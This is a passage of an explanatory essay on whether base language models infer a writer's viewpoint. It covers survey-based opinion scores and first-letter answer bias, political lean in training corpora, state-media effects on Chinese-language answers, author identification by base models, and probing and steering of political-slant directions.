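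A follow-up paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), argues that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People interpret language by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same with a model's output. A judge who says that a continuation sounds like the farmer may therefore be reading the farmer's beliefs and intentions into the text. It is safer to compare the probabilities the model assigns to sentences that fit the farmer and sentences that don't.

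Some output is incoherent even on a generous reading. Andreas's self-contradictory grilled-cheese sample begins with the same sentence twice, then moves through phrases typical of writing about grief. Each phrase plausibly follows the one before, but nobody could coherently mean all of them. Andreas always chose the most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain the contradictions.

That sample did not come from a base model. Kang and colleagues found that newer base models can lose track of a speaker, which suggests that similar lapses persist. However, losing track of someone's mood in a long conversation is a milder fault than contradicting oneself within three sentences.

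### Which results would separate the views

A person who reads the farmer's letter also has only the marks on the page to work from. Bender, Gebru and colleagues themselves say that readers build a partial model of an unknown writer from the text. Evidence that a model relies on surface cues is therefore no evidence against speaker inference. Even the word-counting program is a crude speaker model, because its sum is the mixture formula for two possible speakers, with words treated as independent once the speaker is known. The remaining dispute is about how far the inference generalises.

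| Result | Surface continuation | Speaker inference |
|---|---|---|
| The continuation agrees with a prompt written in one side's usual vocabulary | Expected | Expected |
| It follows the stance when two prompts use nearly the same words for opposite positions | Weak at best | Expected |
| It takes fitting positions on subjects that the prompt never mentions | Only where word associations connect the subjects | Expected |
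| It contradicts itself over a long passage | Expected | Expected if the inference is imperfect |

The second row requires prompts in which wording and viewpoint conflict. An invented letter might begin, "They say a man from the ministry knows nothing about lambs. I was that man for twenty years." Copying and association both make more of the farmer's complaints likely, whereas an inference about the writer makes a defence of the ministry more likely. Bender and Koller describe a 2019 precedent with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. BERT did well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers added versions with one part negated, so that the cue words no longer gave away the answer. A similar fall in a base model's performance on such prompts would support the surface view. Some difference in wording always remains because a stance has to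 appear in some word, so the size of the fall matters and researchers need controls such as swapping styles between stances.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Andreas reviews, comes close to the third row. The researchers asked language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. About 38 percent of the answers were true with a standard prompt, 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20 percent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts contained information about the test questions, so literal copying cannot explain the change. Association might still explain it, because the professor and the conspiracy theorist differ in vocabulary as well as in their regard for truth. A cleaner test would give both the same style and then ask about a subject with no verbal connection to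 the prompt.

The way a text drifts over a long passage might distinguish the views, although contradictions do not. Induction heads can keep copying a phrase while it stays in the context, and every repetition gives them another instance to copy. If the model only continues patterns, the farmer could still grumble about "a man from the ministry" on page five while arguing for the lynx. If the model has revised its estimate of who is writing, his style and opinions should tend to change together.

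## The view that a base model carries a default viewpoint

Suppose the prompt is only the title "Some thoughts on the release of lynx". The title doesn't indicate whether the writer is a hill farmer, a campaigner, a biologist or a journalist, but the model still has to continue the text. According to the third view, it will tend to write from the perspective most common in its training corpus.

In the speaker mixture, a default viewpoint corresponds to the factor $p(z)$ in Bayes' rule, the starting weight of speaker $z$ before the prompt provides any evidence. Suppose a corpus contains two friendly documents about lynx for every hostile one. If a prompt fits both sides equally well, the probability of a hostile writer stays at 33 percent, a log-odds of −0.69. The four words from the earlier word-counting example, each twice as common in hostile letters, add 2.77, which raises the log-odds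 to 2.08 and the probability to 89 percent. With equal starting weights, the probability would be 94 percent. The starting weight can therefore largely determine how a model continues a bare title but have little effect on how it continues a letter.

Understood this way, the default viewpoint is part of speaker inference. A stronger version holds that the model keeps favouring the same viewpoint even when the prompt clearly indicates another. The farmer's letter would then turn friendly towards lynx more often than the evidence in it justifies. Only this stronger version conflicts with the claim by Shanahan and colleagues that a base model has no authentic voice. The weaker version is compatible with it because a starting weight describes a population of speakers. In the example, about two-thirds of the continuations of a neutral title would be friendly and a third hostile, and none need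 be lukewarm, whereas a person who mildly favoured lynx would write mildly favourable letters every time.

### Whose text gets into the corpus

People who publish a lot start with more weight in the training data than people who publish little, and developers' filters then change those weights. Gururangan (2024), in *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models*, tested the filter that OpenAI used to pick out high-quality web pages for GPT-3 by running it on articles from American school newspapers and comparing the scores with statistics about each school's area. Scores tended to be higher where homes cost more and residents had more education. The filter also favoured topics that are common in Wikipedia and news reports, but it did not favour articles from reliable news sources over articles from unreliable ones.

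A filter like this gives more weight to writers from wealthier places. But where people live is only loosely related to what they believe, so the result does not predict which way a model will lean. Opinion polls offer a more direct test because they record how many people in each group hold each view.

### Asking base models survey questions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal finance. Four of the models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The researchers warn that j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning, since AI21 Labs did not fully describe its training.

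They measured a model's default in three steps:

1. They gave the model a question and its lettered answers, with no information about who was answering.
2. They read off the probability of each letter as the next token, left out the option of refusing to answer, and rescaled the rest to add up to one.
3. They compared this distribution with the distribution of people's answers.

The second step discards much of the probability. On average, the letters received at least 30 percent of a model's probability, so for some models much of the rest went to text that was not an answer.

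The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10 percent of the probability from one answer to the next costs 0.1, and moving it two answers along costs 0.2. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is therefore closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". With $N$ answers, the largest possible distance is $N-1$. The score divides by this maximum, subtracts the result from one, and averages over the set of questions $Q$:

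$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that the two distributions match on every question. These are some of the scores for the base models and for text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI:

| Group | j1-grande | j1-jumbo | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
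| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the views of base models are closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate to conservative politics, and of Protestants and Roman Catholics. They suggest that the models resemble each other because they all learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and well-paid people. All 60 groups in the study matched the American public better than any of the nine models did.

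The differences between groups are small. For the base models, the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched ideological groups is at most about 0.03. On a question with four answers, a model could gain that much by moving 9 percent of its probability to an adjacent answer. For davinci, liberals score only 0.001 higher than conservatives. The smallest model, ada, has 350 million parameters, 500 times fewer than davinci, yet it scored higher than every other model for all five ideological groups and all five income groups. That result would be unlikely if the score measured how well a model had learned public opinion.

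The researchers also tried to change the defaults. For 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, they told the model which group it belonged to, using an earlier survey answer, a short biographical reply or an instruction to pretend. Most models then matched the named group somewhat better, though ada did not. The improvement was similar for all groups, so a model still matched the groups it had matched badly before less well than the others. This gives some support to the stronger version of the view. But a label such as "Democrat" also gives the model little information, and Kang and colleagues argue that short lists of traits fail to bind a model to one speaker.

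### Answers that follow the letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, used the same method with questions of fact. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Americans divide almost evenly on the question about their sex, while nearly all of them answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A base model spread its answers about as evenly on one question as on the other, and how evenly depended mostly on the model's size.

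The cause was largely the lettering. All the models favoured the answer labelled "A", and models with a few billion parameters or fewer did so most strongly. To measure this, the researchers repeated each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders if there were too many. They then compared how often the model chose "A" with how often it would have done so by chance:

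$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{model chooses A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers. Suppose a model gives 70 percent probability to whichever answer comes first. On the question about sex, it seems to represent a mostly male population if "male" is answer A and a mostly female one if "female" is answer A. Averaging over the two orders gives each answer 50 percent, which removes the effect of the lettering. If the model also preferred one answer for its content, that preference would remain in the average.

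After averaging, the base models' answers were spread nearly evenly across the options on every question, whatever the model's size. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4's answers came closest to those of the human populations, but were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

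### What a random answer scores

An even spread does surprisingly well on the score that Santurkar and colleagues use. Suppose that people choose the four answers to a question in the proportions 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent. For ordered answers, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the differences between the running totals. For people, the running totals are 10, 30 and 70 percent, and for a model that answers at random they are 25, 50 and 75 percent. The differences are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.40, so the score is $1 - 0.40/3 \approx 0.87$. Other models would do worse:

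| How the model answers | Its distribution (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.87 |
| Always with the most popular answer | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.77 |
| With the public's proportions in reverse | 30 / 40 / 20 / 10 | 0.73 |
| Always with the first answer | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.37 |

A model with no opinion scores higher than one that always chooses the most popular answer, and a model that reverses the public's views still scores 0.73. Scores of around 0.8 are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anyone's opinions.

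Random answers also make a model appear to represent some groups better than others. The random model scores 0.97 against a group whose answers split 20, 25, 30 and 25 percent across four options, but 0.70 against a group that splits 5, 10, 25 and 60 percent. The first score is higher only because that group's answers are more evenly spread.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated their analysis with the Pew questions. The most evenly spread answers came from people with low incomes among income groups, moderates among ideological groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. Base models appeared to represent these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models appeared to represent badly, gave the least evenly spread answers in their categories. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the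 order of the answers, but this check cannot rule out the simpler explanation, because the models' answers are evenly spread once the effect of order is removed.

The explanation also accounts for a puzzling result with GPT-3. Its quality filter favoured text from areas with expensive homes, yet the GPT-3 models ada and davinci appeared closest to people earning less than $30,000. One might have expected the opposite if the survey scores reflected who had written the training text. The scores make sense if low-income respondents have the most evenly spread answers.

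A model can have a leaning even when its average is even, because a strong preference for one letter can hide a preference for an answer. Suppose that labelling an answer "A" adds 4 to its log-odds and labelling it "B" subtracts 4, and that the model also prefers one answer for its content by 0.5. Without the letters, that answer would get 62 percent. With them, it gets 98.9 percent as A and 2.9 percent as B, which average to 51 percent. If the letters shift the log-odds by only 1, the average is 60 percent, which preserves most of the preference. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover the 0.5 in both cases. The masking is most serious for small models, which have the strongest bias towards "A". The near-even answers of large base models are therefore better evidence that the method finds little default opinion.

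### What an even answer leaves open

The objection concerns defaults measured without a speaker in the prompt and has little bearing on prompts that are rich in viewpoint. In the speaker mixture, an even spread can come from speakers with firm and opposite opinions. If half of them give four answers probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the other half give 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, each answer averages 25 percent. A prompt containing a letter from one side could still move the model most of the way to that side's distribution.

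However, averaging over speakers cannot explain the census results. A model that sampled a respondent from almost any realistic population would mostly answer "no" to the question about giving birth. An even spread of answers suggests that the prompt did not lead the model to continue as a respondent. Lettered options followed by the word "Answer" look like an exam, and exam setters usually spread the correct answers over the letters. A base model that treats the prompt as an exam and cannot tell which answer is correct might therefore give each letter a similar probability. Scoring the stance of free continuations avoids this problem.

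Adding a speaker to the prompt does not necessarily solve the problem if the answer format stays the same. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested the instruction-tuned model Phi-3-mini on survey questions, both with a persona in the prompt and after further training to match particular groups. Reversing the order of the answers changed the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model favoured later answers. Two sets of answers whose averages differ by 0.20 can score at most 0.80 on the measure of similarity that Santurkar and colleagues use. Changing the layout can therefore have a much larger effect than the differences of about 0.03 between ideological groups. The result comes from one small instruction-tuned model, but it is a reason to be cautious about any persona test that measures opinions through lettered answers.

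### Political leanings in the training text

Another approach examines the training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training text of three open base models: OLMo 2 13B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral and largely non-political. In Dolma, the main corpus for OLMo 2, 4.2 percent of documents leaned left and 1.5 percent leaned right. Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones in the other pretraining corpora, by factors of 2.3 to 3.1.

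The classifier's errors make these factors uncertain. On a test set of news articles, it mislabelled 14.1 percent of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5 percent as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Since more than 90 percent of the documents in the corpora are neutral, such mistakes could account for much of the difference. The error rate must be lower for ordinary web pages, because the classifier labelled less than 7 percent of them as political, but nobody knows whether it still mislabels more neutral pages as left-leaning than as right-leaning.

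Ceron and colleagues also checked for a skew without using the classifier, by counting documents from news outlets with a known leaning and correcting for the fact that most outlets on their list lean left. By this measure, left-leaning outlets supply 59.3 percent of such documents in Dolma and 62 percent in RefinedWeb, the Falcon corpus. The direction is the same, but the ratio in Dolma is about 1.5 to 1, or 0.38 in log-odds. In the word-counting example, one word that is twice as common on one side adds 0.69. A skew of this size could influence how a model continues a bare title, but a few words of evidence should overcome it.

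Political leaning also varies with the kind of page. Among the largest sources in Dolma, blogs account for 17 percent of right-leaning documents and 12 percent of left-leaning ones, while prominent news outlets account for 7 percent and 11 percent. If these are shares of all the documents the classifier labelled as political, left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text by about 4 to 1 in the news outlets but only 2 to 1 on the blogs. A headline and a chatty opening line might therefore give the model different starting weights, even if neither mentions lynx.

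To see whether the models follow the corpus, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 political statements from European voting-advice websites. They used six wordings of each statement, including a negation and a reversed version, with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement, which they summarised as

$$S = \frac{A - D}{A + D},$$

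where $A$ is the number of times the model agreed and $D$ the number of times it disagreed. A model that always takes the same position scores 1 or −1, and one that changes its position with the wording scores close to 0. The researchers combined these scores into stances on eight policy issues, giving more weight to consistent answers, and compared them with the stances of training documents on the same issues.

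The average correlation was 0.87, and the correlation between OLMo 2's base model and Dolma was 0.88. Where the training text favoured a policy, the models usually did too. For example, most of the base models supported environmental protection and a larger welfare state and opposed restrictions on migration, though Pythia slightly favoured such restrictions. On foreign policy, the base models took the opposite side from their training text, perhaps because the statements were mainly about the European Union, while the documents were about wars, trade and American policy.

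A high correlation shows that two sets of stances rise and fall together, even if one set is much weaker than the other. The base models' stances were weak, and their answers often changed with the wording. The correlation also rests on only eight issues. Because the stances in Dolma correlate at 0.99 with those in the corpora for Falcon and Pythia, the result cannot show that a model follows its own corpus rather than web text in general. Ceron and colleagues accept that it does not establish a cause. They do show that base models lean faintly in a consistent direction, and that this lean survives changes in wording and does not depend on lettered answers. After post-training, OLMo 2 leaned in much the same direction but more consistently, so a chatbot's firm opinions could come from a base model whose answers were far less settled.

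### A different default in each language

Even a title alone shows what language its writer is using. If a government controls much of what people publish in a language, the starting weights for that language should favour the government. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this, with China as their main case, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

CulturaX is an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long runs of words with newspaper articles written from government scripts or with articles from a Communist Party study app. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government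 or news sites. Because most of the wording had spread to other sites, removing official sites from a corpus would leave most of it in place.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a base model from Meta trained on little Chinese text, with up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about similar topics from similar dates, and a third on general web text. They then gave every version the same instruction tuning in English, asked 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics, and used GPT-4o to judge which of two answers was more favourable to the government.

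The project's web page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, compares Llama 2 after instruction tuning alone with a model further trained on scripted articles. After only 6,400 of these articles, the further-trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model replied that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China is a democratic country.

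This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training text and saw the answers change. The other state-controlled news and the general web text also made answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, so additional Chinese text alone does not explain the result. Two features of the experiment make it difficult to apply to base models. The new documents came at the end of pretraining, and Waight and colleagues note that the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most, so the same articles scattered through a whole corpus might have less effect. All the answers also came from instruction-tuned models. Every version had the same tuning, so the differences between them must come from pretraining, but their size could be quite different in a raw base model. The 80 percent figure is also a count of how often one answer was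 more favourable, so a small but consistent change could produce it.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. Commercial chat models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, chat models also tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English when the country's press was less free. These results concern post-trained models and could have several causes, but they fit the idea that one model has a different default viewpoint for each language.

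### The assistant as a default speaker

Newer corpora include text written by AI assistants, which older ones lacked. A base model that continues the title about lynx with a balanced list of arguments and an offer of further help has adopted a chatbot's viewpoint. If it did the same halfway through the farmer's letter, it would no longer be writing from the farmer's viewpoint.

How likely this is depends first on how much assistant text the pretraining data contains. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts typical phrases in two pretraining corpora and two sets of post-training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a corpus that predates ChatGPT. It occurs rarely in the other corpus, Dolma, and is about 9,500 to 17,500 times as common in the post-training data, adjusted for the size of each data set. Pretraining text has many sentences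 about chatbots, such as those containing "the chatbot said", but very few written from a chatbot's point of view.

A speaker who is rare in the corpus can still get much of the weight on certain prompts. Suppose that only one document in a thousand is by an assistant, but that a prompt such as "Explain the arguments for and against releasing lynx" is a thousand times as likely to open an assistant's document as any other kind. The assistant then gets about half of the weight. It gets almost none for the farmer's letter, which few assistants would write. On this account, the assistant is a default for requests and questions, so people who test base models with them will see it more often than its share of the corpus would suggest. Mid-training on instruction data, as with Olmo 3, raises the assistant's starting weight.

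Phrase counts suggest a way to find out how often a base model writes as an assistant and how strong a prompt has to be to prevent it, although the counts alone don't show either. In ordinary English, people say they don't have "time" more often than they say they don't have "feelings", by a factor of 96 in the Pile and 125 in Dolma. In post-training data, the assistant most often says it doesn't have "access" to something, which is seven to nine times as common there as not having "time". If a base model given the prompt "As an AI language model, I don't have" simply continues with the most common phrase in ordinary English, "time" should come next. A high probability for "access" would suggest that the model had learned the assistant's habits of speech, whereas "feelings" might come from stories about machines.

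The political lean of base models probably comes from something other than chatbot text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which does not contain the assistant's stock phrase, so chatbot text can hardly explain its stances. Yet in the test by Ceron and colleagues, those stances mostly pointed the same way as those of OLMo 2 and Falcon. They were weak, so this is modest evidence. Experiments that change how AI systems are portrayed in pretraining data can test the influence of such text more directly. A simpler comparison would give Pythia and a recent base model the same bare titles and half-finished letters, and count how often each begins to write like an assistant.

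## What the model infers about the speaker, and whether the inference drives the text

A model that keeps track of who is writing should sometimes be able to name the writer. In February 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, using 143 words from a recent article by one of its writers, Timothy B. Lee. The model named Lee as the author, although Meta had released it in 2024, before the article existed. But when the model continued the article, it imitated his writing poorly, perhaps because its training data contained too little of it.

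In a set of forum comments, janus describes a similar test of GPT-4-base, the base model behind GPT-4, and gives the probabilities. Each prompt was a forum comment followed by "comment by" on a new line. The prompts used two comments from under the same post, one by the pseudonymous essayist gwern and one by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. janus also tested davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff.

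| Model | Author of the comment | Probability of "gw" next | Probability of "Beth" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-base | gwern | 84.6% | 0.005% |
| GPT-4-base | Barnes | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| davinci-002 | gwern | 1.3% | 0.003% |
| davinci-002 | Barnes | 0.3% | 0.01% |

The token "gw" almost always leads to "gwern", and GPT-4-base gave gwern a probability of about 92 percent, including the capitalised spelling. For Barnes's comment, it gave three other names slightly higher probabilities than hers.

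Part of gwern's advantage is the prior probability of his name, which gets 2.4 percent even for a comment that Barnes wrote. GPT-4-base gave odds of about 16,000 to 1 for gwern over Barnes on his own comment, but only 0.4 to 1 on hers. By Bayes' rule, both figures include the same prior odds, so dividing one by the other leaves only the evidence in the comments, a factor of about 39,000. For davinci-002, the weaker model, the odds were 500 to 1 and 30 to 1, a factor of about 17. Its odds favored gwern both times, but less strongly on Barnes's comment.

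These anecdotes cover one article and two comments, so they don't show how often a base model names the right author across hundreds of texts. A systematic test would also need a base rate. If one author wrote 30 percent of the test passages, a program that always gave that name would be right 30 percent of the time.

The subject of a text can also reveal its author. janus's prompt did not mention LessWrong, the forum where the comments appeared, but the model gave substantial probability only to people who comment there. As janus points out, few people write publicly and perceptively about language models without sounding like academics, so the subject and style leave only a handful of candidates. The model could identify those candidates without inferring anything about gwern's values. Conversely, no model could name the invented farmer above Carrow, but it might still infer what he thinks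 of officials.

### What a probe measures

Looking inside the model avoids the need for a name. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, explain how to fit a linear probe, the kind of classifier that Andreas used on his toy network. For letters about lynx, the method would work as follows:

1. Collect letters and label each one $y = 1$ if its writer is hostile to lynx and $y = -1$ if the writer is friendly.
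2. Run the model on each letter and record a list of activations, $x$, at a chosen place in the network.
3. Find the weights $\theta$ that best predict the labels, by minimising $\sum_i (y_i - \theta^\top x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$.
4. Test the probe on letters that it was not fitted to.

The second term in step 3 penalises large weights. Without it, a probe that takes thousands of activations as input and is trained on a few hundred letters could fit almost any labels by luck. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's score.

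A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the writer, but the model may not use it. For example, a model could have only two activations. The first, $x_1$, is the log-odds that the next word is hostile. The second, $x_2$, is 1 for hostile writers and −1 for friendly ones, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A probe on $x_2$ would always classify the writer correctly, even though removing $x_2$ would not change the text the model writes.

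The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the label. For example, if hostile letters usually mention lambs, a probe that detects lambs will classify most letters correctly but misclassify a shepherd's friendly letter about lambs as hostile.

### What steering adds

Steering tests whether a direction affects the text. As the model writes, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha\theta$, and compare the result with its normal output. In the two-activation model, adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the probability of a hostile word from 50 to 73 percent, while adding 1 to $x_2$ changes nothing.

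If steering changes the text as predicted, the direction can influence what the model writes. It might still have little effect on the model's ordinary writing, especially if steering requires a larger change in activations than any real prompt would produce. A stricter test would be to copy in activations from a real text by a different kind of speaker, much as Andreas did when he started his toy network from the average state for A-type articles.

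### Networks trained only to predict

The best-known early result comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a type of LSTM to predict the next character of a product review. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in the forum thread *Transfer Learning with OpenAI's Unsupervised Sentiment Neuron*, the network had 4,096 units and learned from 82 million Amazon reviews. This training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

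The researchers then fitted a linear sentiment classifier to the 4,096 units, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and a threshold on one unit alone separated positive from negative reviews with about 92 percent accuracy. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the researchers could also control the sentiment of generated reviews by overwriting that unit's value.

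A network trained only to predict text thus contained readable information about the writer's attitude, and changing that information changed the text it produced. However, the unit covers only one trait, and whether a reviewer likes a blender is little evidence of what the reviewer knows, wants or values. The surface view can also account for the result. A unit that added up approving and disapproving words would behave like the word-counting program for lynx letters, and it would help prediction because a review that starts out angry usually stays angry.

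A different line of work asks whether networks perform the full calculation that Bayes' rule requires. Its test case is a hidden Markov process, a source that moves between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on its state. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a probability for each state, and these probabilities together form what the field calls a belief state. If $b_i$ is the current probability of state $i$, then after the token $x$ the new probability of state $j$ is

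$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ik}},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Andreas's toy encyclopedia is a special case in which the hidden state, the type of author, never changes within an article.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai (2024) and four co-authors trained transformers on the output of such processes, including one with three hidden states. A belief state over three hidden states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For some processes, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A linear map from the transformer's activations to the triangle reproduced this pattern. A network that kept only a rough guess at the current state would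 not produce such fine detail.

*Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* (2024), a talk abstract by Shai, adds that the inferred belief states contain information about the entire future, not just the next token. This matters for perspective because speakers with different views often use the same next word. After "There is a meeting on Thursday and I am going to", a farmer who opposes lynx and one who supports them would both probably write "it". A model that stored only what it needed to predict that word could lose the difference between the two farmers and then write the wrong speech for the meeting.

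The processes are artificial and have only a few hidden states, while writers differ in many more ways. Like probe results, the evidence concerns only what the activations contain. Even in simple settings, transformers may compute the answer differently from an optimal predictor. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues find that intermediate representations are closely related to an optimal predictor's belief states but differ from them. The results make it more plausible that a base model could track a speaker as the mixture formula describes, but they don't show that one trained on web text does.

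### Truthfulness and political slant in instruction-tuned models

Larger models have given more detailed results, but many of those results come from models with post-training. For example, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to recognise this group as a truthful persona. They tested the idea with TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' set of questions with popular false answers.

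Joshi and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca's activations as it processed a question, before it generated any of the answer. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65 percent. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it identifies, and the researchers averaged it over the truthful and untruthful classes, weighted by class size. If about 39 percent of the answers were truthful, as in a later test, always predicting "untruthful" would score 46 percent, and guessing at random in those proportions would score 52. The probe was therefore better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

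The probe became more accurate as it saw more of the question, and it beat random guessing in five of the six largest categories, so topic alone cannot explain its accuracy. It may still have detected trick questions, since many questions in the set assume something false. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up the style of a question or its false assumptions. A model's activations could show that it is likely to answer a question falsely even if it has inferred nothing about a speaker.

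In a second experiment, they trained Alpaca further on truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on unrelated questions. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality should not teach a model that one day's weather says little about the climate. As controls, they trained other copies of Alpaca on ordinary questions from two data sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

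| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | A separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

The controls show that practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement. But the researchers point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned to reject assumptions. On the separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score by only 5 points, less than the margin of error of about 10 points on each score. Untruthful training lowered it by 23 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The training changed something general in how the model answered, but because it altered the model's parameters, this experiment cannot identify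 which internal representation was responsible.

Kim and colleagues come closer to connecting a representation with the text. They studied political slant in three chat or instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna families, each with 7 billion parameters. They asked the models for a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations of every attention head just before the statement began. From these activations, probes predicted each politician's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale based on voting records. The probes for the best single heads gave rank correlations of about 0.85 for politicians they had not been fitted to. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

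Because the prompts contained names, the probes might have retrieved only what the models remembered about each person. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts that asked for a statement from one of 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with published ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. Memory of the politicians' scores can't explain this result, but the names of news outlets also have political associations.

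The researchers also used the probes to score essays word by word. In essays that presented both sides of an issue, the score turned liberal where the text argued for immigration and conservative where it argued against it. A person writing a balanced essay doesn't change sides between paragraphs, so in these examples the probe measured the argument at that point in the text, which may differ from the writer's own view.

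To steer the models, Kim and colleagues added the probes' directions to the activations while the models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement, after the researchers checked that its ratings closely matched those of ten people with varied politics. When they steered at least 64 attention heads, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models, so the directions do influence the text. Stronger steering than in this test made the text incoherent or incomplete.

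The effect also depended on which layers they changed. Changes to the early and middle layers worked, while changes from the middle layers to the last had almost no effect. Yet the best single probe for Vicuna read a head in the 24th of 32 layers. Changing an activation that a probe reads well may therefore have little effect on the text, as in the model with two activations. In a follow-up, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) writes that it is still unclear how such representations contribute to a model's decisions.

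### Steering base models towards the assistant

One steering experiment, in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), used base models trained on web-scale text. The researchers first asked instruction-tuned models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations when it answers as its usual assistant, minus the average over all the roles it fully adopted. Moving a model's activations along this axis should make the speaker more or less like the assistant.

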